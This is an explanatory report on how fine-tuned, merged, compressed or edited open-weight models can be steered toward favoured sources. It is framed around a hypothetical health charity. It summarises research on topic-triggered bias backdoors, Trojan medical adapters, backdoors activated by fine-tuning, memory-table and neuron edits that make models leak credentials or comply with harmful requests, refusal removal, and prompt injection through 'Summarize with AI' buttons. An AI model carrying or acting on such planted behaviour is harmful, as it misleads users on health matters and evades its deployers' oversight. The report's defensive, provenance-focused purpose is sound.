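# Security of fine-tuned and modified open-weight models against steering toward misleading sources

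## What source steering is and how modified models differ from hosted ones

An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Developers usually keep the training data and process private, which is why Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, prefer the term to "open source". A hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude, runs on computers that its provider controls, and people reach it through an app or a programming interface. Organisations use both kinds to answer questions from documents. Software searches the web or a private library and adds the text it finds to the model's input, a step called retrieval, and the model then writes an answer with citations.

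Source steering means causing a model to trust, cite or recommend particular sources more than their reliability warrants. "Trust" here means that the model gives a claim more weight when it is attributed to that source, which can be measured.

Companies already try to steer AI assistants toward their own sites. Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* (2026) reports that Microsoft's security researchers reviewed 60 days of data and found 50 distinct prompts aimed at making assistants treat a company or website as a trusted source. The prompts were linked to 31 organisations in 14 industries, and many sat behind website buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Search Engine Journal's *Microsoft: 'Summarize With AI' Buttons Used To Poison AI Recommendations* adds that the organisations were real businesses, not scammers, and that several prompts concerned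 health or financial sites. This is direct evidence about source choice, but it counts attempts rather than changed answers, and Microsoft says that some behaviours reported earlier no longer work in its own assistant, Copilot. The prompts also worked through the assistants' stored memory and left the models' parameters unchanged, whereas someone with an open-weight model can change its parameters directly.

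### Steering, mistakes and honest preferences

Steering favors one source over others that are at least as good, and does so across many questions. Models also make many citation mistakes that involve no steering, such as attaching the wrong link to a true statement or inventing a report. These mistakes tend not to favor any particular source.

Unintended bias is harder to tell apart from steering, because it also consistently favours some sources over others. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested twelve models from six providers for source preference, meaning the change in a model's answer when the same claim is attributed to a different source. In one experiment, they had each model pick one of three articles on each of 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that sets left, centre and right coverage side by side. When they swapped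 the outlets' names among the articles, the picks shifted with the names, and most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets even when those names were on right-leaning stories. The smaller models showed weaker preferences. Khan and colleagues do not establish a cause, but they found that an outlet's rank did not follow from how often its name appears near the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large training collections.

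A preference can also be sound. When the same researchers asked models to recommend seminar readings, the models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health and medical papers and 19% of the time for computer vision papers, which is reasonable for a medical journal. A deployer (the person or organisation that puts a model to use) may also instruct its model to prefer national health services and say so on its website. Those sources merit the preference, and the public can see it and object.

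Deliberate steering and accidental bias can be hard to tell apart in practice. Suppose someone trains a medical model mostly on one publisher's articles because the licence was cheap. The model may then favour that publisher's links even though nobody meant to promote them. Intent matters for blame, but a deployer who has only the finished model file cannot determine it. The deployer has to start by checking whether the model favours a source more than its parent did, and whether the source deserves it. Comparing the model with a hypothetical neutral one would be misleading, because the parent probably favoured some sources too.

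### A health charity and its model

In a hypothetical case, a small health charity wants to answer the public's questions online. It downloads a medical version of an open 8-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. A large company trained the original model. A second party, perhaps a university group or someone known only by a username, trained it further on medical text and uploaded the result. The charity then trains the model on a few thousand of its own past replies so that it answers in the charity's usual plain tone, connects it to web search and puts it on its website.

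The charity has ordinary reasons for all this. Lawyers at Cooley note in *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) that companies are adding open-weight models as usage fees rise and many everyday tasks prove not to need the largest systems. Tse and colleagues point to privacy, since a local model lets an organisation keep sensitive data on its premises. This matters for health charities because people tell them things they would rather not send to a technology company.

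At least three parties have shaped the model before the public uses it. The charity is the deployer, and because it did some training, it is also a modifier in the everyday sense, though separate legal tests apply.

### What a modifier can change

A model's weights, or parameters, are billions of numbers that training has adjusted. The model turns text into lists of numbers, multiplies them by the weights through many layers, and ends with a probability for each possible next word. A preference for a particular website is usually spread across a great many weights, and a person who opens the file sees only numbers, with no line that states the preference.

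Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The software compares the model's output with the desired answer and adjusts the weights to make that answer more probable. If the examples keep citing one publisher, the model can learn to cite that publisher as well as learning the medical content. The nearest direct measurement comes from Khan and colleagues, who compared two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a model the same size as the charity's. The Chinese company DeepSeek had fine-tuned one on reasoning text from its own larger model, R1, and Meta had trained the other to follow instructions. The two versions had markedly different source preferences. No one has shown that either company was trying to steer the model toward particular sources, and because the comparison is between two kinds of further training, it does not isolate the effect of either one. Still, it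 makes it hard to assume that a fine-tuned model keeps the source preferences of the model it was built from.

An adapter achieves a similar effect with far fewer numbers. In LoRA, the most common kind, the original table of weights W stays fixed and the software adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, giving W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A with an inner width of 16 together hold about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. The adapter is a small separate file that anyone can swap, stack with others or merge permanently into the weights. The charity's own training produced an adapter.

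Merging combines two or more models, usually descendants of the same base, by arithmetic on their weights. The simplest method is to average them. Merging needs no training data, so the person doing it may know nothing about what the models learned.

Compression usually means quantization, which rounds every weight so it can be stored with less precision. A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values and a 4-bit number has 16, so the charity's model shrinks from about 16 gigabytes to about 4 and fits on a cheap graphics card. The aim is to keep the model's behaviour the same, but small shifts are likely. Many deployers download a stranger's compressed copy instead of making their own.

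Direct weight editing targets one association in a model. The editor identifies the weights that store it and calculates a change to them, leaving nearly everything else as it was. This precision also makes the method useful for planting a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Kobie (2026) reports in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft has shown that small weight changes could do this but says it has not seen the technique in use.

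Activation steering changes a model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as it processes text, and leaves the weights untouched. By comparing the activations for contrasting texts, such as confident and doubtful ones, a modifier can find a direction v associated with a quality such as confidence. The modifier then adds a multiple of v to the activations h while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αv. Because this change is made in the software that runs the model, inspecting the weight file will not reveal it.

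Removal of refusals, or "abliteration", uses the same idea in reverse. The modifier finds the direction r that separates requests the model refuses from requests it answers, and subtracts the part of the activations that lies along it: h becomes h − (h·r)r, with r scaled to length one. The subtraction can be built permanently into the weights. A search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face returns more than 8,000 models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. This figure suggests how common altered copies have become, though it covers refusal and not source choice. Whoever made the charity's medical model had an innocent reason to alter it, since refusals interfere with plain answers about drug doses.

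### One question, from search to citation

A woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks the charity's assistant whether turmeric capsules are safe for her. The model first writes a search query. "Turmeric warfarin interaction" tends to bring up pharmacists' pages, while "best turmeric capsules with warfarin" tends to bring up shops. The search engine searches its index, a stored catalogue of pages, and returns perhaps twenty results. A ranking program puts them in order, and the system opens the top five and adds their text to the model's input, beside the woman's question and the charity's standing instructions. If a hospital page warns of bleeding and a supplement seller's page calls the capsules safe for everyone, the model has to resolve the conflict, write an answer and attach links.

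Altered weights can affect how the model words the query, handles disagreement between sources and chooses links. In some systems the model also decides which results to open, and altered weights can affect that choice too. Clean search results offer only partial protection because the bias is in the model itself and is therefore present in every conversation.

The second way to steer a model is through instructions, either in the text that a deployer places ahead of each conversation or in entries in an assistant's memory, like those that the "Summarize with AI" buttons were designed to plant. Instructions can shift a choice considerably. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, choose among Amazon sellers. When they told it to put price first, it picked the cheapest offer 70% of the time, up from 48.4%, and when they told it to value speed, it picked the fastest seller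 69.3% of the time, up from 53.9%. But in the news experiment, telling models not to favour any outlet did little, and sometimes strengthened the preference. Instructions may add a leaning more easily than they remove one, which would be bad for defenders, but the contrast may owe as much to the tasks as to the instructions. The sellers were unknown names with visible prices and delivery times, while the news outlets had reputations that the models had absorbed in training.

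Someone can also manipulate the search index by flooding it with pages or pushing the ones they favour up the ranking. In a private library, they only need to upload documents. The charity's model might weigh evidence flawlessly and still give a dangerous answer because it never received the hospital page.

The last entry point is the fetched pages themselves. A page can contain false claims or an indirect prompt injection, an instruction hidden in its text that the model follows as if the user had given it. Microsoft's researchers found such instructions in documents, emails and web pages. The entry points can also reinforce each other. Many of the sites that used the "Summarize with AI" trick had comment threads or forums, and Microsoft warned that an assistant that has come to treat a site as authoritative may treat user posts there the same way.

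In all four cases, the woman sees the same supplement seller's link under her answer. The charity can narrow down the cause by saving the fetched pages and giving them to the original model with the same question and instructions. If only the medical version favours the seller, the charity has reason to suspect the weights.

### Who filters, monitors, updates and recalls

Instructions, search indexes and fetched pages are weak points in both hosted and open-weight models. With an open-weight model, more people can also alter the weights, and the provider's staff are no longer there to notice. In a joint paper that Scovetta (2026) announced in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, Microsoft and NVIDIA write that hosted models frequently come with the provider's guardrails and security monitoring, whereas open-weight models often arrive as bare files, so the organisation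 that runs one may have to supply those controls itself. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* quotes their central caution: "Weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk." The risk also depends on how the system is used and what safeguards surround it.

The table shows how responsibilities are usually divided. The division varies by contract and product, and a cloud company that runs an open-weight model for a customer may take on some of the deployer's responsibilities.

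| Arrangement | Filtering | Monitoring | Updates | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Provider | Provider | Provider, often without notice | Provider can roll back or withdraw the model |
| Hosted model that the customer has customised through the provider's service | Provider; the customer can add more | Provider watches for misuse; the customer must check what its own examples changed | Provider; the customer may have to repeat the customisation | Provider can switch it off |
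| Unmodified open-weight model | Deployer | Deployer | Developer may publish a new version; the deployer decides whether to install it | Nobody can recall the copies; the deployer can take its own service offline |
| Modified open-weight model | Deployer; a modifier may have weakened the built-in refusals | Deployer | Someone must redo the modification on the developer's new version | Nobody can recall the copies; the deployer can take its own service offline |

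The sharpest difference is that a developer can recall a hosted model but not an open-weight one. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside testers found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over 3 million downloads a month. If OpenAI stopped distributing it, every existing copy would still work.

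Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) argue in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that providers change a hosted model's weights, prompts, retrieval and filters without announcement while keeping its public name. A charity that tested a hosted model's choice of sources in March could not be sure it was using the same model in June. Downloaded weights stay the same until somebody changes them, but Tse and colleagues observe that a fix to an open-weight model works only where downstream developers choose to adopt it.

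The provider stays involved when a customer fine-tunes a hosted model, but this helps less than one might hope. Casper and colleagues cite several studies that used providers' own fine-tuning services to undo safeguards. Those studies concern harmful behaviour, not sources, but a provider would find training examples that subtly favour one publisher even less alarming than harmful ones.

Losing the provider's filters matters less than the charity might fear. Providers design them mainly to catch harmful requests and outputs, so a polite paragraph about turmeric with a link to a shop would probably pass. Losing protection against injected instructions, which Microsoft says Copilot has, is more serious, and the charity would have to build or buy its own. Microsoft and NVIDIA also say that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections without reducing its performance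 on tasks, so a good score on a medical exam would not show that those protections still work. Their statement does not settle whether such changes also weaken a model's judgement of sources.

The two companies recommend layers of control that an organisation can change quickly, including input filtering, output moderation, access restrictions and human oversight. They plan later papers on the systems and applications around a model, which include the search index and the fetched pages. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that NVIDIA followed up in December 2026 with Model Risk Bench, a set of testing and repair tools developed with Microsoft and others. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis now also uses the joint paper's risk categories in a public safety ranking, which tests models on harmful and legitimate requests.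 Such a test can show whether a model refuses too little or too much, but it would not show which of two health websites the model prefers.

That leaves the charity with most of the work, and however carefully it checks its own system, it could still miss a problem that someone else finds. If a researcher discovers next year that the medical fine-tune favours a particular supplement seller, the company that trained the original model cannot warn the charity directly because it cannot see who is running the model. Whoever uploaded the medical version may no longer be active. Unless someone at the charity watches the model's download page, the charity may never learn of the problem.

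## How steering can be built into a modified model

Whoever uploaded the charity's medical model could have made it favour one supplement seller in several ways. Researchers have built and measured such attacks mostly on related behaviours, such as the tone a model takes toward a politician or the drug it recommends. The attacker may control the whole training process, one small adapter file or a handful of weights. In most of these experiments, the model appears to the user to work normally.

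### Backdoors that a topic switches on

Early backdoors in language models usually had a code word as their trigger, often a rare string that ordinary users would never type, so somebody had to get that word into the prompt. When the trigger is a topic, such as blood thinners, people who write to the charity set it off just by asking about that topic. Testing can also easily miss this kind of trigger. If one question in 200 concerns blood thinners, a test of 100 randomly chosen questions has a 61% chance of containing none.

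*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) compared topics with code words as triggers in more than 1,000 evaluations. The attacker in this study is the model builder, whereas in most earlier studies it was an outsider who slipped bad examples into somebody else's training data and kept the number small to escape notice. The model builder fine-tunes a public model, controls every training example and uploads the result to a site such as Hugging Face. The charity's unknown uploader is in the same position. The downloader sees a respectable score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, but does not know the trigger.

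The researchers tried to make Llama-2-7B-chat, a Meta model from 2023, either hostile or warm toward abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI. They used five methods and varied the poisoned share of the training examples from 5% to 100%. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, rated how negative each answer was from 0 to 10, and the researchers divided the rating by ten. The table gives averages over the three topics and all the poisoning levels for the basic version of each method.

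| Method | Trigger | Negativity after planting hostility | Negativity after planting warmth | MMLU score after planting hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | None | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| Virtual prompt injection | Topic | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Topic | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Preference training | Topic | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Composite backdoor | Several code words together | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
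| EmbedX | Code word | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.43 |

Virtual prompt injection trains the model on slanted answers written by a stronger model, until it behaves as though every question on the topic came with a hidden instruction. It roughly tripled the negativity without lowering the MMLU score, so a deployer who relied on that benchmark would not detect the change. Das and colleagues think it worked best because GPT-4 wrote its training answers, whereas the other methods used the weaker Llama's own output.

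The averages understate what a model builder can do, because someone who controls the training process can poison every example, which an outsider could hardly do. Ordinary fine-tuning barely changed the model's attitude to OpenAI (0.15) when 5% of the examples were poisoned, but negativity reached 0.58 when all of them were.

Stronger steering sometimes visibly damaged the model. The highest score before any attempt to remove the backdoors was 0.61, for hostility toward Biden. It came from preference training, which shows a model pairs of answers and rewards it for producing one over the other. That model's exam score fell to 0.21, below the 0.25 expected from guessing, so anyone who tested it would have discarded it.

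In a variation, the researchers trained models to give a normal answer first and then add the slanted passage. With virtual prompt injection, this roughly doubled the negativity on abortion, from between 0.20 and 0.25 to about 0.5. A reader who skimmed the opening of such an answer would see nothing odd. Das and colleagues could later weaken most of the backdoors, but this reduced accuracy or required more computing power.

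Their results come only from the Llama-2 family, which is old. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* offers some evidence from newer models. Its author planted a backdoor that responds to the kind of software project a model is working on, and reports the same outcome in every model validated. The models differed in origin and internal design, and included OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and coding models from Alibaba and Cohere. The backdoor produced unsafe code, so the result supports the idea that a subject can act as a trigger in current models, but it doesn't show anything about which sources they prefer.

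### Why praise was harder to plant than hostility

None of the five methods made the Llama model much more positive. The best score was 0.10, only 0.03 below the unaltered model's, and preference training often left the model more negative than before.

Part of the explanation is that the model was already friendly, as the inventors of virtual prompt injection suggested when they saw the same imbalance. Das and colleagues add that the favourable training answers started out less probable under the model than the hostile ones, so fine-tuning had to do more to make them likely. They tested this by measuring perplexity, which rises as a text becomes less probable under a model. A perplexity of 6 means, roughly, that the model is as uncertain as if it had to pick each next word from six equally likely ones. The favourable answers had a higher perplexity than the hostile ones for OpenAI (7.53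 against 6.03), Biden (7.24 against 5.39) and abortion (6.07 against 5.59).

The scoring may also exaggerate the attacks' failure. The instructions to GPT-5-nano defined zero as "no negativity (positive, or supportive)", so a fair answer and a gushing one could both score close to zero. The experiment shows that the attacks removed little of the remaining negativity, but it is weaker evidence of whether they added praise.

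The imbalance suggests that someone promoting a source might attack its competitors. A model chooses which of the available pages to cite, so by calling a hospital's leaflet outdated, it can send a woman who takes warfarin to a supplement seller without praising the seller. Das and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from how citation works, and a deployer who looked only for suspicious enthusiasm would miss it. A model can also recommend something in a flat tone, and researchers had much more success planting a specific recommendation than a general attitude.

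### Adapters that recommend an attacker's drug

In *The Philosopher's Stone*, Dong, Xue and colleagues (2023) hid their attack in what they called Trojan adapters. The attacker knows roughly what the victim wants, such as a medical chatbot, and chooses a trigger that that kind of user would type in ordinary use. The attacker never sees the victim's questions and, because an adapter is a small file, needs only consumer graphics cards to train it.

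Of these experiments, the medical test is closest to the charity's situation. Dong and colleagues built medical adapters for ChatGLM2, an open-weight Chinese model, and poisoned 100 of the training examples, or 1%. When a prompt contained the trigger, the model recommended the attacker's chosen drug with a probability above 92.5%.

This seems to conflict with the failure to plant warmth, because recommending a drug is also a favourable act. The most likely reason for the difference is that a drug's name is a short, fixed piece of text that a model either produces or does not, while warmth is spread over a whole answer and the Llama model was already quite warm. If so, the difficulty of planting praise offers little protection against a planted product or link.

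The researchers designed two attacks to get people to download the file. In one, a stronger language model rewrites the poisoned examples so that the false recommendation reads like ordinary medical knowledge. In the other, the attacker trains an adapter to strongly associate the trigger with the target, then merges it with someone else's popular adapter, which supplies good answers to ordinary questions. On a model with 13 billion parameters, this merging attack raised the probability of the attacker's keywords from about 50% to nearly 100%. It also worked when the researchers loaded the adapter into Alpaca and Vicuna, two models derived from the original LLaMA, so an attacker does not need to know exactly which version a victim runs.

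The poisoned adapters scored as well as clean ones on truthfulness, and both GPT-4 and human judges rated their answers as comparable or better, so a user comparing adapters would have had no reason to avoid them. Performing well on other tasks helps this kind of attack reach more users, because useful adapters attract more downloads.

Dong and colleagues told Hugging Face what they had found and, on its advice, looked through the projects on a vulnerability-reporting platform. They found no reports of Trojan adapters. This is only mildly reassuring, because they had also shown that a poisoned adapter can pass for a good one, so people might not notice one to report it.

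### Behaviour that waits for the victim's own training

The charity trained its downloaded model further on its own past replies. *Watch Your Steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) showed that training by the victim can bring out behaviour a stranger has planted, rather than dilute it as the charity might expect.

In one attack, the attacker controls only the model that the victim downloads. Before publishing it, the attacker repeatedly simulates the fine-tuning that a future user might do and adjusts the weights so that the unwanted behaviour appears after the simulated training but not before. The attacker also adds random noise to the weights, which makes the behaviour more likely to emerge under training that the simulation did not cover. The fine-tuning itself activates the behaviour, so nobody has to type a trigger.

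In the advertising test, Gloaguen and colleagues tried to make models mention a fast-food chain by name in their answers. They attacked two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Microsoft's Phi-2, then fine-tuned them on four public datasets and checked 1,500 answers for the name. It appeared in 0.3% of answers before fine-tuning. Afterwards, the rate depended heavily on the dataset.

| Victim's training data | Llama-3.2-1B | Phi-2 |
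|---|---|---|
| Medical research questions | 48.3% | 43.8% |
| Mathematics | 27.5% | 65.3% |
| Programming | 11.3% | 47.2% |
| General instructions and answers | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Clean versions of the same models, fine-tuned in the same way, almost never produced the name, so the datasets did not cause it. The researchers attribute the result in the last row to general question-and-answer data teaching the model to give ordinary replies, which conflicts with inserting the advertisement. The charity's past replies are medical, like the data in the top row, but they are also plain answers to all sorts of questions, like the data in the bottom row, so it is unclear how often its model would produce the name.

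Using an adapter would help the charity. When Gloaguen and colleagues trained an adapter on the medical data, the chain's name appeared in 8.8% of answers, compared with an average of 43.6% over five repetitions when they updated all of Llama's weights. On programming data, the rate with an adapter was 0.2%. Changing the speed of training or the algorithm that adjusts the weights brought every rate below 6%. They describe the attack as strongly robust to the user's choices, which seems overstated given these figures. However, the attack did survive longer training, still affecting 31.1% of answers on the medical data after five times as many steps.

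At a rate of 8.8%, an assistant that answers 1,000 questions a month would name the advertiser about 88 times, but a volunteer who read ten answers could easily see nothing wrong.

The attacked models also lost some ability before anyone fine-tuned them. Phi-2's score on ARC, a test of school science questions, fell from 76.3 to 66.5. A careful comparison with the original model would reveal the drop, but a user choosing among dozens of unfamiliar models might not look for it. Simulating so much training took enough computation that the experiments were limited to models of 3 billion parameters or fewer. It is not yet known whether the method works at 8 billion, the size of the charity's model.

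Gloaguen and colleagues extended the attack so that the advertisement appears only if the model has been fine-tuned and the prompt contains a keyword. Tests of the downloaded model would miss this, as would tests of the fine-tuned model that didn't include the keyword. They also drew on earlier attacks in which compressing a model, instead of fine-tuning it, activates the planted behaviour. Someone who modifies a model could therefore plant behaviour that stays hidden until the model has been prepared for use.

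An attack on image recognition can depend on a similar pair of conditions. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes BadBone, which needs both the victim's customisation and a trigger in the picture. With the trigger alone, the attack succeeded 0.10% of the time, the same as in a clean model, but after customisation it succeeded close to 99% of the time. The customisation was prompt learning, which takes less compute than fine-tuning, and image classifiers do not cite sources, so BadBone adds support only for the mechanism.

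### What poisoning costs

Several researchers have shown that this does not require a large budget. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, needed ten poisoned examples to make a model reliably write code with a serious security flaw. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models proved easier to compromise than smaller ones, so attacks that work on small models may not fade as models grow.

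Paxton-Fear's preliminary experiment is closer to source steering. She fine-tuned a model to prefer a different set of JavaScript coding conventions, and it kept to them even when she explicitly told it not to. Preferring one coding convention is much like preferring one publisher, since both are choices among acceptable options. The result also agrees with Khan and colleagues' news experiment, where instructions to ignore the outlet had little effect. A deployer who suspects a planted preference should not expect a line in the system's instructions to cancel it.

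The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Help Net Security reports that when the researchers ran the model through Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding tool, it leaked a project's credentials once the backdoor's trigger appeared. The researchers controlled only the model. The coding tool came from another company and worked as intended, so a deployer cannot rely on reputable software to make an untrusted model safe.

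*How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes a planted behaviour that involves a web address. Its author slightly changed the first layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct to produce BadSeek, a nearly identical model that writes the author's own web domain into code. A citation similarly puts a chosen address in front of a user. But BadSeek was writing code, not answering a health question, and it was not choosing among competing pages.

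### Edits to a model's memory and to single neurons

Some newer open-weight models, unlike those discussed so far, contain a very large table of learned values, which they look up as they process text. DeepSeek calls its version Engram, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a related design. This memory table is part of the model's parameters, separate from the documents that retrieval adds and the notes an assistant keeps about its user.

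The table works by exact lookup. A short run of words, or pieces of words, always leads to the same rows, which give a list of numbers e. The model compares e with its current activations h to calculate a gate α between 0 and 1, which is higher when the stored values fit the context. Leaving out a smoothing step, h then becomes h + αWe, where W is a learned matrix that converts e into a form that can be added to h. Activation steering uses almost the same sum, but here the addition is part of the model's design, and what it adds is stored in the downloaded file.

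Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BadEngram*, tested whether an attacker could plant a backdoor by changing this component alone. They first built a model with only 14.2 million parameters that had to choose the correct tool from five. It chose the attacker's tool 96.6% of the time when the trigger was present and 0.1% of the time when it was absent. Its accuracy on clean inputs was 99.6%. To confirm that the backdoor worked through the memory, they restored the original memory values or forced the gates shut, and the attack's success rate fell to 0.32% or less. The attack also succeeded 90.3% of the time when they changed only the parameters that transform and gate the table's contents, leaving the table itself unchanged.

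They then altered 0.019% of the parameters in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, again without changing the table, so that the trigger would make the model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. They tested this on two standard collections of requests, using a separately altered copy of the model for each. With the trigger, the model complied with 47.8% of the requests in HarmBench and 64.0% in AdvBench. Without it, the rates were 0.9% and 0.0%. These results are weaker than the tiny model's, but they come from a full-size model that people can download.

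Only the memory differs from the original model, so a deployer who compared just the main weights would find no difference. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next stores the memory in the same files as the rest of the model, so comparing complete files would expose the change. DeepSeek's design allows the memory to be distributed separately, in which case an attacker could replace it without changing the main file.

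The memory seems convenient for steering by name, since it looks up short word sequences such as the names of drugs or health organisations. It seems less convenient for steering by topic, because "warfarin" and "blood thinner" lead to different rows, so an attacker who relied on the table would have to cover many phrasings. Both points are inferences from the design, because Fogel and colleagues tested tool choice and refusals, not steering toward sources.

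Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes an even smaller change, made with the weight-editing technique that Kobie reported, which Microsoft calls Lazarus. The researchers found neurons that almost never activate and, without retraining the model, repurposed fewer than ten of them to recognise a trigger and make the model output a command. An agent with the altered model passed standard safety evaluations, then downloaded and ran the attacker's code when the trigger appeared during a routine task.

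Lazarus forces one fixed output, which would suit a planted link better than a general leaning toward a publisher. The attacker also need not be the model's developer. Microsoft notes that a compromised account or storage system would give enough access, so even a model that an organisation trained itself is exposed. The charity could choose a medical model with no steering built in and still end up using an altered one if somebody broke into the server where it keeps the file.

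### Training a model when to cite

All these attacks change what a model says or what it does as an agent. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, trained citing behaviour for a benign purpose, to get models to add citations where readers want them.

In one study, people saw pairs of Wikipedia sentences and chose which one needed a citation more. Discarding broken items left 2,596 judgements. People wanted citations most for medical statements, which they chose over vaguely worded ones 75.9% of the time. Eleven language models were given the same pairs, and even the best agreed with the human answer only 62.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

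Wikipedia editors mark certain sentences "Citation needed", and that label is probably common in training data. Llama 70B chose sentences that had carried the label 74.8% of the time, while humans chose them 58.7% of the time. Ando and Harada interpret this error as an unintended effect of the training data.

They then used about half the judgements for preference training on five open-weight models. Agreement with humans rose by a relative 11.8% in the smallest Llama, 9.1% in the next size up and 9.7% in Mistral Large, which went from about 60% agreement to about 65%. Llama 70B and Mistral Small agreed with humans slightly less often than before. Citing behaviour can therefore be trained with a modest amount of data, though not dependably.

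The experiment covers when a model should cite, but not whom. The training method could also use pairs in which both answers make the same claim and one links to the favoured publisher, but Ando and Harada did not try this. Controlling when a model cites could still mislead people. If the model gives a link for a seller's reassuring claims but not for a hospital's warning, readers can check only the seller's claims.

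### From drugs and advertisements to sources

The drug and advertising results apply to sources better than the results on tone do. A publisher's name or web address is a short piece of fixed text, like a drug's name, and BadSeek shows that a modified model can produce a chosen address. If the charity's assistant wrote its links from memory, there would be little reason to expect a supplement seller's address to be harder to plant than a drug's name.

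Retrieval makes the attacker's task harder. In many systems, the model cites a fetched page by its number and ordinary software turns the number into a link, so an address that the search never returned would not appear in the answer. The modified model would have to recognise the seller's page among the five that the system opened and choose it, wherever it appeared in the list. Models can clearly recognise sources, since Khan and colleagues changed which articles models picked by swapping the outlets' names. An attacker would therefore be strengthening an existing tendency. The attacker could also train the model to write search queries that bring up shops, and every link in the answer would then be a real search result.

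The fetched pages also contain evidence that a steered model must override. The advertising test counted how often a brand name appeared in an answer, and a model can add a brand name without contradicting anything. To cite the seller on turmeric and warfarin, the model must disregard a hospital page in the same input that warns of bleeding. That page might outweigh a planted preference, or the preference might determine which source the model cites because the pages disagree. The results on drugs and brand names don't show which would happen.

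The models tested for steering also differ from the charity's. The drug recommendations came from systems released in 2023, the tone results from Llama-2, and the advertisements from models much smaller than the charity's. Studies of newer and larger models planted other behaviours, namely writing unsafe code and complying with harmful requests. It would be surprising if these models could not also be modified to steer users toward a publisher, but that is a judgement by analogy with those behaviours.

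A direct test would be to train a model to favour one publisher on one topic, give it and its parent model the same questions and the same fetched pages, and compare the links they provide. Das and colleagues instead measured tone, Dong and colleagues measured keywords and agents' commands, and Gloaguen and colleagues measured brand mentions and refusals. Their results make it plausible that a stranger could have steered the charity's model, but they don't show how often the steered model would choose the seller's page over the hospital's.

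## Checking where a model came from

Before testing how its medical model behaves, the charity should find out exactly which file it has and who made it. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend this order in the joint paper that Scovetta announced in October 2026. Help Net Security quotes their advice to "establish provenance before behavior". Provenance is the verifiable record of who produced a model file and from what. The companies reason that "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves."

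A test result applies only to the tested file. If the charity cannot identify that file, it cannot tell whether next month's copy is the same. The checks, in order, are listing everyone who changed the model, comparing file hashes, verifying any signatures, refusing files that can run code on loading, and recording whatever remains unverified. The evidence for these checks concerns files and their origins, and does not directly show which sources a model favours. A model can pass every check if its own maker planted a preference in it.

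### Listing everyone who changed the model

The record starts with the base model and has an entry for each later fine-tune, adapter, merge and compression. Each entry names the person or organisation responsible, the exact version and where it was downloaded. A merge needs an entry for every parent model. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification, sometimes in several countries, so any participant has a chance to introduce harmful behaviour and it is harder to say who is accountable.

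Most of this information comes from the model card, which the uploader writes and can falsify. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) warns that a model described as trained from scratch may be an altered copy of another model. Cisco's toolkit, the Model Provenance Kit, tests whether two models share an origin. It first compares their configuration files and treats models with identical designs as related. If the result is unclear, it compares the weights, including the geometric relations between the lists of numbers that represent word fragments. Those relations differ between original training runs and survive fine-tuning.

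The charity should insist on a match in the weights. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all build models from the same components, so a configuration file cannot show whether anyone copied the weights. Even a convincing match would confirm only that the medical model descends from the base named on its card, and would not show what the medical training added.

### Comparing hashes

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number called a digest. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one bit of a 16-gigabyte model changes about half the bits of the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same digest. If the digest of the charity's download matches the one the publisher announced, the download is identical to the publisher's file.

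Checking a model's digest catches edits that a person reading its answers would miss. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) took five and a half minutes to change about 5,600 of Phi-2's 2.78 billion parameters (0.0002%) so that the model output a planted marker in response to a trigger. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's first choice of next word matched the original's at every position he checked. His edit planted a short piece of text rather than a preference for a source, but any edit to the weights would change the digest.

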